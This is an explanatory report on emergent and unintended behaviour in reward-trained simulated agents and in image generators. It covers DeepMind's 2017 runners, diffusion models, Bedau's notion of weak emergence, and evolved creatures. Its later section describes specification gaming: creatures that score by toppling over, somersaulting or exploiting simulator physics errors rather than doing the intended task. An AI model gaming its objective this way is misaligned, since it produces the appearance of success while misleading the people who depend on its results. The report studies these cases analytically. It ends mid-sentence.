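# Unexpected behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents, and how it differs from the Loab images

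## How reward-trained agents and image generators work, and what "emergent" means

Machine-learning systems sometimes produce behaviour or images that nobody asked for. In 2017 a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, trained simulated bodies to move forward over obstacle courses, and some of the human-shaped ones ran with their arms flailing. In 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson reported that an image generator kept returning the same woman's face, which Swanson named Loab. Both results surprised people, and both have been called "emergent". To judge whether the same kind of process produced them, we need to know how each type of system learns and be clear about what "emergent" means, because people use the word for several different things.

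### Training by reward

DeepMind made its runners with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called the policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the observation and outputs the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

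For the runners in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), the observation contained the angles and speeds of the body's joints and the height of the ground ahead. The action was a set of turning forces at the joints, 21 of them for the human-shaped body.

As a toy example of the update, suppose a simulated creature has only two actions, a step that covers 1 metre and a leap that covers 3, and its reward is the number of metres covered. The policy starts at 50 per cent for each, so the average reward is 2. If the creature leaps, it earns 1 more than the average, and the update raises the odds of leaping by an amount that depends on a step size the designer chooses. With a common update rule and a step size of 0.4, the chance of a leap rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. If the creature steps instead, it earns 1 less than the average, and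 the update lowers the odds of stepping, which also raises the chance of a leap to about 60 per cent. Another round raises it to 66 or 73 per cent, depending on which action the creature takes, and after a hundred or so rounds the creature leaps almost every time.

Real tasks are longer, and an action can reduce the agent's reward several moments later. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per moment, a creature that strides 2 metres three times in a row scores 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, while one that lunges 4 metres and then stays on the ground scores 4. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the strides, even though the lunge gets more reward at first. Heess and colleagues used a method based on the same principle as the toy update. It weights the change to the network by the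 reward that followed an action, minus a baseline. They also limited how far any one update could move the policy, because estimates from a batch of runs are noisy.

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on how the creature covered the ground. Give it a third action, a sideways roll that also covers 3 metres, and the update treats a roll exactly as it treats a leap. The formula that turns behaviour into a score is the reward function, and it scores only what its terms measure. For their four-legged body, Heess and colleagues used this one:

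reward = v + 0.05 n − 0.01 ‖u‖²

Here v is forward speed, n ranges from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and the last term subtracts a little for joint effort. The reward has a large term for progress and small terms for posture and effort, but none for gait or jumping. The body still learned to jump over gaps.

Designers often want this openness because they may know what result they want but have no good way to write down the movements that lead to it. Heess and colleagues, for example, say that a sensible reward is hard to design for jumping, crouching and turning. But a reward formula can have high-scoring solutions that its author never pictured. Heess and colleagues also warn that optimising a naively chosen reward can give results that do not match the designer's expectations.

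Chance also affects which solution an agent learns. The network starts with random weights, the policy picks actions at random according to their odds, and in DeepMind's runs the program generated a new course for every attempt. A number called the random seed fixes such choices for one training run. If a creature can leap or roll for the same 3 metres, whichever movement it happens to try more in the early rounds gets a head start. Two runs with different seeds can therefore end with one creature that mostly leaps and another that mostly rolls, both with top scores. Heess and colleagues saw large differences between seeds in their human-shaped body, some with no difference in performance, which they took as a hint of alternative strategies. In such cases the reward explains why the agent learned a behaviour that scores well, but not why it learned that particular one.

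### From noise to a picture

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. Swanson has not named the software behind Loab, so the explanation below covers diffusion models, a common and well-documented type.

The training data are real pictures. The training program spoils them with random noise, and the network learns to predict that noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later text-to-image systems built on. At each training step the program takes a picture, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, draws some noise, and mixes the two:

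noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a is close to 1 at the lightest noise level and close to 0 at the heaviest, where less than 1 per cent of the original picture's strength is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The program measures the error, called the loss, as the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it.

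For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a is 0.64, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, and with a noise of 1.0 the mixed value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise of 0.7, the loss is (1.0 − 0.7)² = 0.09. That prediction also implies an original value of (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.725, which is brighter than the true 0.5. A better prediction of the noise therefore gives a better estimate of the original picture. This works because, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the prediction covers all the noise between the clean picture and the current state, not only the noise added in the last step. The network can separate noise from picture only to the extent that its weights have captured what pictures tend to look like.

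To generate something new, the program reverses the process. It starts with random noise, then repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 of these steps. Here the random seed fixes the starting noise and the later additions, so a different seed gives a different picture even with the same model and description.

The 2020 experiments used no text. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, gave diffusion models a general way to take in a description and greatly reduced the computing needed to train them. Training a powerful model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days (a GPU is the type of chip that does most of this work). They therefore used a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress each picture into a much smaller set of numbers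 and to turn those numbers back into a picture. The diffusion happens among the compressed versions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents this split between compression and generation as the key idea of the design. The space of compressed versions is called a latent space. Each picture's list of numbers is a point in that space, and similar pictures tend to lie close together. People also use the term for the lists of numbers in which a model represents text.

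The description enters the network through cross-attention. During training, the network receives captions along with the noisy pictures. A text encoder turns each caption into lists of numbers, and at each location in the picture the network draws on the parts of the text most relevant to that location. *A-STAR* (2023) illustrates this with a prompt that contains a cat and a bird, where the network's attention to each word falls on the corresponding part of the picture. According to *A-STAR*, when someone types a prompt, the system encodes the text, draws a random point in latent space, removes noise step by step with the text as an input, and unpacks the result into an image.

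Developers can strengthen the prompt's influence on the image. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes training one network to predict noise both with a label for the picture and with an empty label. For a text-to-image model, the label is the caption. At each step of generation, the program makes both predictions and combines them. *Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the difference between the two predictions as a direction towards the prompt, and the guidance weight as the length of the step in that direction. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight of 1 gives 0.5. A weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is beyond both predictions. A negative weight would reverse the step, moving away from the prompt. Swanson was using a setting of that general kind when Loab appeared.

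### What the training measures

The runner and the image generator both learn by optimisation. In each case, a program adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to improve a number, so both systems have an objective.

But the runner's reward measures the results of the agent's own behaviour, while the diffusion model's loss measures how well the network predicts noise in existing pictures. If a gait survives training, the agent has used it, or something close to it, many times, and it survives partly because of the reward it earned. In Ho and colleagues' method, each training step handles one picture at one noise level, and training never runs the full chain of 1,000 steps that makes a new picture. A newly generated picture has therefore never received a score, so past success at a task cannot explain why the model produces it.

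Training does favour some outputs over others. Ho and colleagues derive their loss from a bound on how probable the model makes the training pictures, so a lower loss generally goes with outputs that look more like the data. If faces are common in the data, they will be common in the output. But training pushes the overall spread of outputs to match that of the data. It doesn't favour any particular face for what it achieves, because a face has no task to perform.

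People do judge the finished pictures, and their judgement influences the design. Ho and colleagues compared their simplified loss with the stricter version that the mathematics suggested, using a standard set of small images. They used a common measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. The stricter loss scored 13.51 and the simplified one 3.17, and they preferred the simplified one for picture quality. They chose between whole training methods after training had finished. A developer could also train a finished generator on ratings of its pictures. That training would use a reward, so the generator would differ less from the runner.

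### What people mean by "emergent"

Language-model researchers often call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and larger ones have it. This report doesn't use the word in that sense, because comparing a reward-trained runner with Loab doesn't require knowing what happens as models grow.

More often, "emergent" means that the designer did not specify the result. Heess and colleagues use the word this way when they ask whether training can produce behaviours "not directly incentivized via the reward function". Which behaviours qualify depends on what counts as specifying. Their four-legged body earned a small reward for keeping its torso upright, so the reward formula partly specified its posture, but the formula had no term for jumping. Walking is an intermediate case, since the formula rewards speed and walking is one way to achieve it.

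"Emergent" can also mean that the designer did not predict the result, which is easy to confuse with not specifying it. Heess and colleagues started from the premise that rich behaviour would emerge from simple rewards if the surroundings were varied enough, so they were hoping for something like the jumps even though they did not specify them. A programmer can also write a rule that fixes a result exactly and still fail to predict it. Surprise is a poor guide for sorting cases by their causes, because it also varies between people and fades with repetition. A second flailing runner is less surprising than the first, even though the same process produced both.

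A more exact definition, which does not depend on surprise, comes from philosophy. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system S made of small parts and a rule D that determines how those parts change. A large-scale state of S is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state and any outside influences, in which Bedau includes chance events. Simulation means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result. He contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for. He finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

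Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead, and all cells update together. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are alive. Anyone can work out from these rules what some patterns will do, without running a simulation. In a square of four living cells, for example, each cell has three living neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell nearby has more than two living neighbours, so none comes alive, and the square never changes.

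The R pentomino has only five cells, but it throws off debris in all directions, and Bedau asks whether it will grow forever. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. But the definition requires that no shortcut exist, not merely that none is known. Bedau has a stronger argument for the game as a whole. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer. It follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, a classic result about computers, that no general method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down.

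Bedau argues that the absence of a shortcut is a formal fact about the rule, not only a fact about what people are able to work out. Even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps, only faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the opposite view, which it attributes to work by Wilson in 2013, that a definition based on what can and cannot be derived concerns knowledge, not the nature of the thing itself. The dispute matters to philosophers who want emergence to be a feature of the world, but less for runners and image generators. On either view, weak emergence concerns how one could get from the rule to the result, not whether anything selected the result.

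Bedau finds many examples of weak emergence in the Game of Life, which has no reward or selection. He also finds it in a model by Norman Packard that does have selection. Packard's simulated creatures search a grid for resources, and those that find enough survive and reproduce. Their genes determine how they respond to what they sense, and these genes can mutate. In one version, the mutation rate was itself a gene. Over many generations, the rates settled between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, low enough to preserve useful strategies and high enough to produce new ones. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's strategy genes, the rates rose for a while and then came back down.

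They also ran a control in which selection did not act on the mutation-rate gene, and the rates then changed with no consistent direction. So the label "weakly emergent" fits both a pattern that selection produced and one that it did not. In Packard's model, the control distinguished the two by removing selection and showing whether the pattern disappeared.

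## DeepMind's simulated runners, 2017

Heess and colleagues published the full reward formulas for their runners, so we can calculate how much a given movement raised or lowered the reward. We can then consider how far the reward explains why a simulated body runs with its arms in the air.

Locomotion was a hard test for Heess and colleagues' idea that rich behaviour can come from simple rewards, because gaits depend heavily on the details of the reward. Earlier teams had produced good walking by tuning the reward by hand, but a slight change to it could produce unexpected behaviour. Heess and colleagues suspected a kind of overfitting. A peculiar gait that happens to work on unchanging flat ground can score as well as a sound one, but it should fail more often on varied ground, so training there should favour the sound gait.

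### Three bodies and a changing course

The team built three bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The planar walker has two legs and moves only in a vertical plane, so it cannot fall sideways. It has 9 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and motors at 6 joints. The quadruped has four short legs, 12 degrees of freedom and 8 motorised joints. The humanoid has 28 degrees of freedom, 21 of them motorised, and is by far the hardest of the three to control.

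The courses combined hurdles, gaps, ramps, walls to weave between, and hovering platforms that a body could jump onto or crouch under. A program generated them at random within size ranges the researchers set. The walker received 50 readings of the terrain's height, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. The researchers also split the policy network into one part for the body's state and another for the terrain, and it learned much faster than a single network.

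DeepMind trained the policies with a distributed form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which refines the update in the toy example of the leaping creature. For each action in a batch of experience, PPO divides the new policy's probability of that action by the old policy's probability, then multiplies the result by the action's advantage, which is the reward that followed minus the baseline. If an update raises an action's probability from 0.20 to 0.25 and its advantage is 2, the action contributes 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 to the total that the update tries to maximise, up from 2. PPO limits the size of each update by subtracting a penalty for changing the policy. If the policy changes too much in one round, the program raises the penalty for the next round, and if it barely changes, the program lowers it.

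"Distributed" means many workers, each with its own copy of the body and the course, collected experience at the same time. Each worker calculated a change to the network, and the program averaged the changes before applying them. In tests on flat ground, one batch for the humanoid held 128,000 time steps. The method did as well on those tests as trust region policy optimisation, an established method, and extra workers shortened training considerably.

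### Skills that had no reward of their own

The walker learned to jump over gaps, to clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms. It did so reliably across random seeds. Its reward was:

r = 10v_x + 0.5n_z − |h − 1.2| − 10 × I(h < 0.3) − 0.1‖u‖²

Here v_x is forward speed, n_z measures how upright the torso is, h is the height of the torso above the feet, and ‖u‖² measures effort at the joints. I(h < 0.3) equals 1 if h is less than 0.3 metres, and 0 otherwise.

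The reward formula has no term for jumping and slightly penalises crouching. A walker that lowers its torso from 1.2 to 0.8 metres above its feet loses 0.4 a step. But each metre per second of forward speed earns 10 a step, and a low platform stops a walker that stays upright, so crouching to get under it earns far more reward than it loses.

The researchers built part of the specification for these skills into the course instead of the reward. They put gaps in the track, and a body that couldn't jump stopped receiving reward when it reached one. They did not specify how to jump or when to start.

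The quadruped learned to climb over some obstacles and walk around others, and to turn left and right between walls, with only small variations across seeds. In the main text, Heess and colleagues say they penalised it for leaving the centre of the track, but the quadruped's reward formula in the appendix has no such term. Neither version rewarded turning itself, and the quadruped turned because it had to get past walls to make more forward progress.

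The order of difficulty also mattered. A simulated runner can learn from reward to clear hurdles only if it sometimes clears one by accident and is rewarded for it, which almost never happens if every hurdle is very tall. To test this, the team trained the planar walker on two kinds of track. One mixed high and low hurdles at random, and the other had hurdles that grew taller along the way, so the walker met the tall ones only after passing the short ones. The walker trained on the graded track improved faster on test courses with low hurdles and on those with tall hurdles. The explanation is plausible, but the published curves show only one representative policy, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

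In another experiment, the team trained walkers and quadrupeds either on flat ground or on hurdles, then tested them in conditions they had not met in training by changing the ground friction, joint strength and slope and adding small bumps. The policies trained on hurdles tended to cope better, sometimes by a wide margin. This fits the suspicion about overfitting, although here too the team compared representative policies, not a large sample. The team also tested the humanoid on courses with see-saws and random pushes to the torso, and judged by eye that it was moderately robust.

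### The humanoid's reward

The formula for the humanoid was:

r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| min(v_x, v_max) | Adds forward speed, up to a cap that was usually 4 m/s | 3 m/s adds 3, and 6 m/s adds 4 |
| −0.005(v_x² + v_y²) | Subtracts a little for speed, forwards or sideways | 4 m/s forwards subtracts 0.08 |
| −0.05y² | Subtracts for distance from the centre line | 1 m subtracts 0.05, and 2 m subtracts 0.20 |
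| −0.02‖u‖² | Subtracts for effort, the sum of the squares of the 21 control signals | A sum of 10 subtracts 0.20 |
| +0.02 | Adds a constant for every step until the attempt ends | Always 0.02 |

A humanoid that runs along the centre line at 4 m/s therefore earns 4 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 3.94 a step, minus 0.02‖u‖² for effort. Running faster doesn't help, because at 5 m/s the speed term is still capped at 4 but the second term subtracts 0.125, so the total before effort falls to 3.895.

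The reward had no term for arms or posture. Only the rule for ending an attempt constrained posture, and the team tried two versions of it. One ended the attempt when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Both versions kept the head high without restricting the arms.

That rule matters much more than you would expect from the small constant. A humanoid that falls loses 0.02 for each step it would have stayed up, plus the reward it would have earned by running, which is nearly 4 a step at full speed.

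Suppose that waving the arms adds 1 to ‖u‖², which lowers the reward by 0.02 a step. Below the speed cap, an extra 0.02 m/s of forward speed, or 0.5% of the top speed, roughly offsets this penalty. At the cap, extra speed adds no reward, but waving could still increase the total reward by preventing falls. Over 100 steps, waving lowers the total by 2, while a fall that cuts off 100 steps at full speed lowers it by about 394. Waving therefore offsets its penalty if it prevents one such fall in about 200 stretches of 100 steps.

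So arm movements reduce the reward only slightly under this formula, and a very small benefit would be enough to keep them. But this doesn't show that they were useful, because they could also persist without any benefit.

### Why a runner might flail its arms

Science Space Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk*, written by a viewer rather than the researchers, gives the clearest description of the humanoid's arms. It describes familiar leg movements but erratic arms, sometimes flailing at random and sometimes held over the head. The writer thought this would waste energy, and noticed that the video never shows the humanoid using its arms to pull itself over a barrier.

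An odd gait can have at least three causes. The movement may help the agent earn more reward. It may barely affect the reward, so training neither reinforces nor removes it. Or training may be stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

Heess and colleagues mention two of these. They say that the humanoid, with so many ways to move, is prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification, to get stuck in local optima, or both, and that this gives "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". A redundancy here is a freedom that the task leaves open, such as where to hold the arms. (Exploiting errors in the simulator's physics is a different problem, which other researchers have met.)

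The first factor is redundancy, because different arm positions can earn nearly the same reward. If two runners had the same legs and speed, but one let its arms hang while the other held them overhead at an extra penalty of 0.02 per step, the second would earn about half a percent less. Training should in principle lower the arms eventually, but the program estimates the value of each movement from noisy batches, in which one fall can change the total by hundreds. The pressure to lower the arms is weak by comparison, so the runner may keep whatever arm position it happened to have when its legs began to work.

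In a local optimum, by contrast, the arm movements can be essential to a bad gait. Suppose a runner leans too far forward and throws its arms back to stay up, earning a reward of 3 per step. Calming its arms alone would make it fall forward, and straightening up alone would make it fall backward. An upright runner with calm arms would earn 3.9, but the policy would have to change both habits together. Training makes small changes and keeps those that raise the reward, so it can stay stuck on the flailing gait indefinitely.

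The differences between runs give some evidence about which of these happened. The planar walker and the quadruped behaved much the same from seed to seed, unlike the humanoid. Some humanoids differed in gait but performed equally well, which suggests that the reward allowed several solutions. Others also learned at different speeds or ended with different scores, which the team took as a sign of local optima. The team attributed the variation largely to the humanoid's many degrees of freedom, but their comparison can't isolate that cause because the walker's reward included terms for the torso's height and angle, and the humanoid's did not.

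For each type of terrain, the team also got several humanoids that performed well and looked good, so a runner probably does not need flailing arms to score well on these courses. The arms may still have helped particular runners stay up.

The paper does not establish which source explains the arm movements, because it never discusses the arms and reports no run with them held still. Two experiments would largely answer the question. First, the team could lock a trained runner's arms. If it ran just as well, the arm movements were not helping it. If it fell, the team could train new runners with locked arms from the start, using many seeds. If the best of these matched the best of the originals, the arm movements had been compensating for a poor gait and were not part of the best solution available.

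### Evidence from robots that arms can help

Later work with robots shows that moving the arms can be useful and doesn't always need its own reward. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation for Digit, a 45-kilogram robot about 1.6 metres tall. The reward put no constraint on arm swing, and the policy had no recorded arm movements to follow. The robot nevertheless swung its right arm forward as it lifted its left leg, as people do. The reward penalised energy use, so they suggest that the swing may save energy. They did not test this by training a policy with the arms fixed.

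Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025) did make that comparison in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a robot whose arms account for nearly 23 per cent of its weight. They trained separate policies for the legs and arms. They rewarded the leg policy for following speed commands and keeping to a stepping rhythm, and the arm policy for regulating the whole body's angular momentum, roughly how much it is twisting or tipping. When they disturbed the simulated robot with random twisting forces, it kept its balance over a range about 23 per cent wider than a version with fixed arms.

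A third version had moving arms but no momentum reward. Over ten walking steps, it produced the largest twisting forces between foot and ground, which can make a foot slip. By this measure of stability, free arms can be worse than fixed ones. This result doesn't carry over directly to DeepMind's humanoid. Lee and colleagues gave the arms a separate reward, so removing the momentum terms left the arm policy with little except terms for smooth movement. DeepMind trained the humanoid's arms and legs together with one reward, and arm movements that caused a fall would have lowered it.

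Lee and colleagues call their robot's arm swing "emergent", but they designed the momentum reward partly to encourage the arms to swing opposite to the legs. The word fits Digit's arm swing better, because the designers neither specified nor demonstrated it.

### Training with curiosity as the only reward

If a movement can appear because it helps with a task, it's worth asking what happens when there is no task. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, ran such an experiment at DeepMind with a simulated robot arm and a small simulated humanoid called OP3. They rewarded the policy for surprise. Alongside the policy they trained a second network, the world model, to predict what the body's next state would be after each action, and the reward grew with the error of that prediction:

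reward = tanh(10 × (predicted state − actual state)²)

The tanh function keeps the reward below 1. Suppose the state is a single number, the world model predicts 0.50, and the true value is 0.70. The squared error is 0.04, and the reward is tanh(10 × 0.04), or about 0.38. After more training on similar movements, the model might predict 0.65. The squared error is then 0.0025, and the reward is only about 0.025. A movement therefore loses most of its reward once the world model can predict it, and the policy has to change to get more reward.

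The humanoid spent about its first 2,000 attempts learning to balance, although the reward had no term for balance. The simulation ended an attempt when the humanoid's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The reward was never negative, so the humanoid could collect more of it by staying up longer. After learning to balance, it began to stumble forwards and backwards. By about 30,000 attempts it was swinging its arms to take bigger steps, and by nearly 40,000 it could stand on one foot with the other leg stretched out and its arms as a counterweight. Around then it also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, and then to sit down without tilting past the limit. By about 55,000 attempts it had gone back to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps that it could land safely.

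This timeline comes from a single run, and the researchers identified the behaviours mostly by watching. They say varied, recognisable behaviours appeared consistently in both the arm and the humanoid. The arm swing may have helped, since the researchers describe a use for it, but they did not train a version with fixed arms for comparison.

The experiment set no task, but it still rewarded movements, in this case for producing prediction errors. That reward shaped behaviour just as the reward for forward speed shaped the runners' jumps. The movements that earned reward kept changing, however, so a behaviour could appear, last for thousands of attempts and then vanish as training overwrote it. To keep the useful behaviours, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the robot arm's policy every 100 attempts, and used five random copies as ready-made skills for a new policy that had to lift a red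 cube. Copies from the middle and late periods sped up learning about as much as extra rewards that the researchers had designed by hand.

### Learning from recorded human movement

In DeepMind's announcement of the runners, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) acknowledged that movements which emerge from scratch "often do not look human-like". They also presented two companion papers that started from motion capture, which records people's movements with trackers. In one, a policy first imitated recordings of walking, running, turning and getting up from the ground, then adapted those skills to stairs and walled corridors. In the other, a network could imitate a movement from one demonstration, and could switch between walking styles without training on examples of such switches.

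In 2022, DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* described two problems with the earlier obstacle-course work. One was the humanoid's "idiosyncratic behaviours", which were amusing but too unnatural to be practical on a robot. The other was the amount of experience needed, because each new policy began with random twitching and quick falls.

DeepMind addressed both problems with a module called neural probabilistic motor primitives. During training, an encoder network compresses the next stretch of a recorded movement into a short code, called a motor intention. A second network, the low-level controller, uses the code and the current state of the body to produce the forces at the joints. Once this pair can reproduce the recordings, the researchers keep the low-level controller and train a new policy for each task, which sends motor intentions to the controller instead of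 producing joint forces itself.

Even random intentions now produce coherent movements, which a new policy can build on from its first attempt. The module also restricts what the policy can learn. A policy that controls the joints directly can keep the runner's arms overhead for a whole race if the reward allows it, but a policy that uses the module tends towards movements like those in the recordings. DeepMind used the method for simulated humanoids that played football and for real robots, including an OP3 that dribbled a ball.

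### Natural gaits in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid training still relies heavily on recorded movement. *PRIOR* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate explicit motions for the robot to follow from methods that use recordings to judge the style of its movement.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, judged style with a technique called an adversarial motion prior. They trained a network, the discriminator, to tell recorded human movement from the robot's. It looks at two successive states of the body, and training pushes its output D towards 1 for human movement and towards −1 for the robot's. The robot then earns a style reward:

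style reward = α × max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4)

The robot receives the full α if D is 1, three-quarters of α if D is 0, and nothing if D is −1. For walking, the researchers set α to 0.3 and weighted style at 20 per cent and the task at 80 per cent, so style could add at most 0.06 a step. The discriminator keeps learning as the robot improves, so the robot has to match the recordings more closely to keep receiving the reward.

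They used the style reward for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping. Recordings of fast, forceful movements were scarce, and the discriminator would have penalised the extreme movements that running and jumping need. In their comparisons, this selective approach did better than using the style reward for all five gaits. Human-like movement isn't always best for a machine. Lee and colleagues raise a similar doubt about imitation, because people have more degrees of freedom than the robots that copy them.

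The rest of Wu and colleagues' reward differs greatly from the five terms of 2017. It includes a reference pattern for the hips and knees, and separate terms for posture, height, smoothness, knee collisions and the swing of the feet. For jumping, they added a penalty for small, pointless hops. In effect, they ruled out odd solutions one at a time. *MoRE* (2025) describes a mixture of the two approaches, with hand-written terms for details such as body height in a crouching walk. Its designers added these terms because recordings alone tied the robot too strictly to the style of the people in them.

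Motion tracking avoids most of this tuning. The reward measures how closely the robot follows a recorded movement from moment to moment, so designers don't need a new formula for each skill. In *SONIC* (2025), Luo, Yuan and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained one policy on 700 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames. They argue that tracking suits such large collections better than a discriminator does, because a policy trained with a discriminator tends to end up producing only a few kinds of movement as the collection grows.

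In simulation, their largest network followed 99.6 per cent of movements from categories it had not been trained on. A trial counted as a success if the height of the robot's trunk, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of the reference, so the figure mainly shows that the robot rarely fell or lost track of the movement. On a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, the policy completed 123 of 124 movements. Its feet were the least accurate part, with an average error of about 5 centimetres, compared with 3 in simulation.

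Other groups have extended the method. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy trained on both motion capture and movements reconstructed from ordinary video, and *MoViC* (2026) presents tracking as an effective way to give humanoids varied whole-body behaviour. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), Amadio and Mingo Hoffman varied the design of a tracking policy one choice at a time. Some choices clearly affected how well the robot followed the movement, while others mainly changed how hard its motors worked or how complicated the training was.

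With tracking, a natural arm swing is not emergent in the sense used for the 2017 runners, because people demonstrated it. Strange gaits are not emergent either. Luo and colleagues' system can produce a drunken or injured walk when a user selects that style.

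## Scoring without doing the task: evolved creatures and a racing boat

DeepMind's runners moved oddly, but they did run, and their reward mostly measured forward speed. Other simulated bodies have earned high scores without doing what their designers intended. These cases help with the comparison to Loab because it is easier to check how much the behaviour added to the score. If a creature falls over instead of walking, we can estimate how much the fall scored, and sometimes the researchers changed the scoring afterwards and saw whether the falling stopped.

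### Breeding creatures by score

Some of the best-known cases come from artificial evolution. In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system that bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genes described its blocks, its joints and a small network that turned sensor readings into forces. The program put each creature in a simulated world for about 10 seconds and gave it a fitness score for how well it did. In a typical population of 300, the best fifth survived and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with the fittest creatures having the most offspring. The offspring were copies or combinations of their parents, usually with random changes. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

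Sims's creatures improved through simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, although the fitness formula served the same purpose as a reward function. Useful genetic changes spread because the creatures that carried them left more offspring. The program did not identify which movements had produced a creature's score or adjust its genes during its life.

A change that raises the score can spread quickly. As a rough example, suppose one creature in a population of 300 has a change that always puts it in the top fifth. Each survivor stays in the population and has four offspring, which inherit the change intact. There are then 5 carriers in the next generation, then 25, then 125, and then all 300. Under either method, a behaviour persists because it scores well.

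Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of such experiments. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. Because they picked the best stories, the collection can't be used to estimate how often evolved solutions go wrong. They think the most common surprise in the field is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

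### Tall bodies that fell over

When Sims first bred creatures to move on land, he measured their fitness by their average ground speed over 10 simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

A made-up example shows why this scored well. Suppose a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples without its foot slipping. Its centre moves 5 metres sideways, so its average speed over a 10-second test is 0.5 metres per second, even though it lies still for most of that time. A short creature that shuffles along at 0.3 metres per second for the whole test scores lower. A longer test wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Over 60 seconds the 10-metre pole averages about 0.08 metres per second, but a 40-metre pole averages 0.33 and still beats the short creature.

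Sims solved this problem by letting each body collapse before measuring its speed. The simulator first ran with no friction and no joint forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at its lowest stable height. A tall pole was therefore already flat when scoring began, so it could not gain speed by falling. With this change, Sims got creatures that crawled, hopped or inched along, and some that rocked forward by wagging a single limb in the air.

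The change also worked as an experiment, a little like Packard's control in the earlier example of evolving mutation rates. When Sims removed the advantage of falling, his creatures evolved other ways to move, which is evidence that they had evolved to fall because it scored well. We have no evidence this strong that the score explains how the runners moved their arms.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, evolved creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

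Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still gained nothing. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the somersault counted as a huge jump.

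Sims had used a similar measure for jumping, the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersault scores nothing, because the head comes down as the foot goes up. The two measures sound almost the same, and Krcah had to look at the creatures to see that his had failed, because nothing in his figures showed it.

Designers can block some loopholes before any creature uses them. For swimming, Sims measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so creatures couldn't score by swimming in circles. He also gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so one big push at the start counted for less.

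### Energy from errors in the physics

Sometimes the fault is in the simulated world rather than the score. Sims bred his swimmers for speed and expected them to paddle or wriggle, but some twitched small body parts very fast and moved forward at impossible speeds.

They gained this speed from the way the simulator calculated motion. It advanced in small time steps using the Euler method, which takes the speed and force at the start of a step and treats them as constant until the next one. The errors are tiny for slow movements but grow for fast ones. For a weight swinging on a frictionless spring, the simplest version of the method gives:

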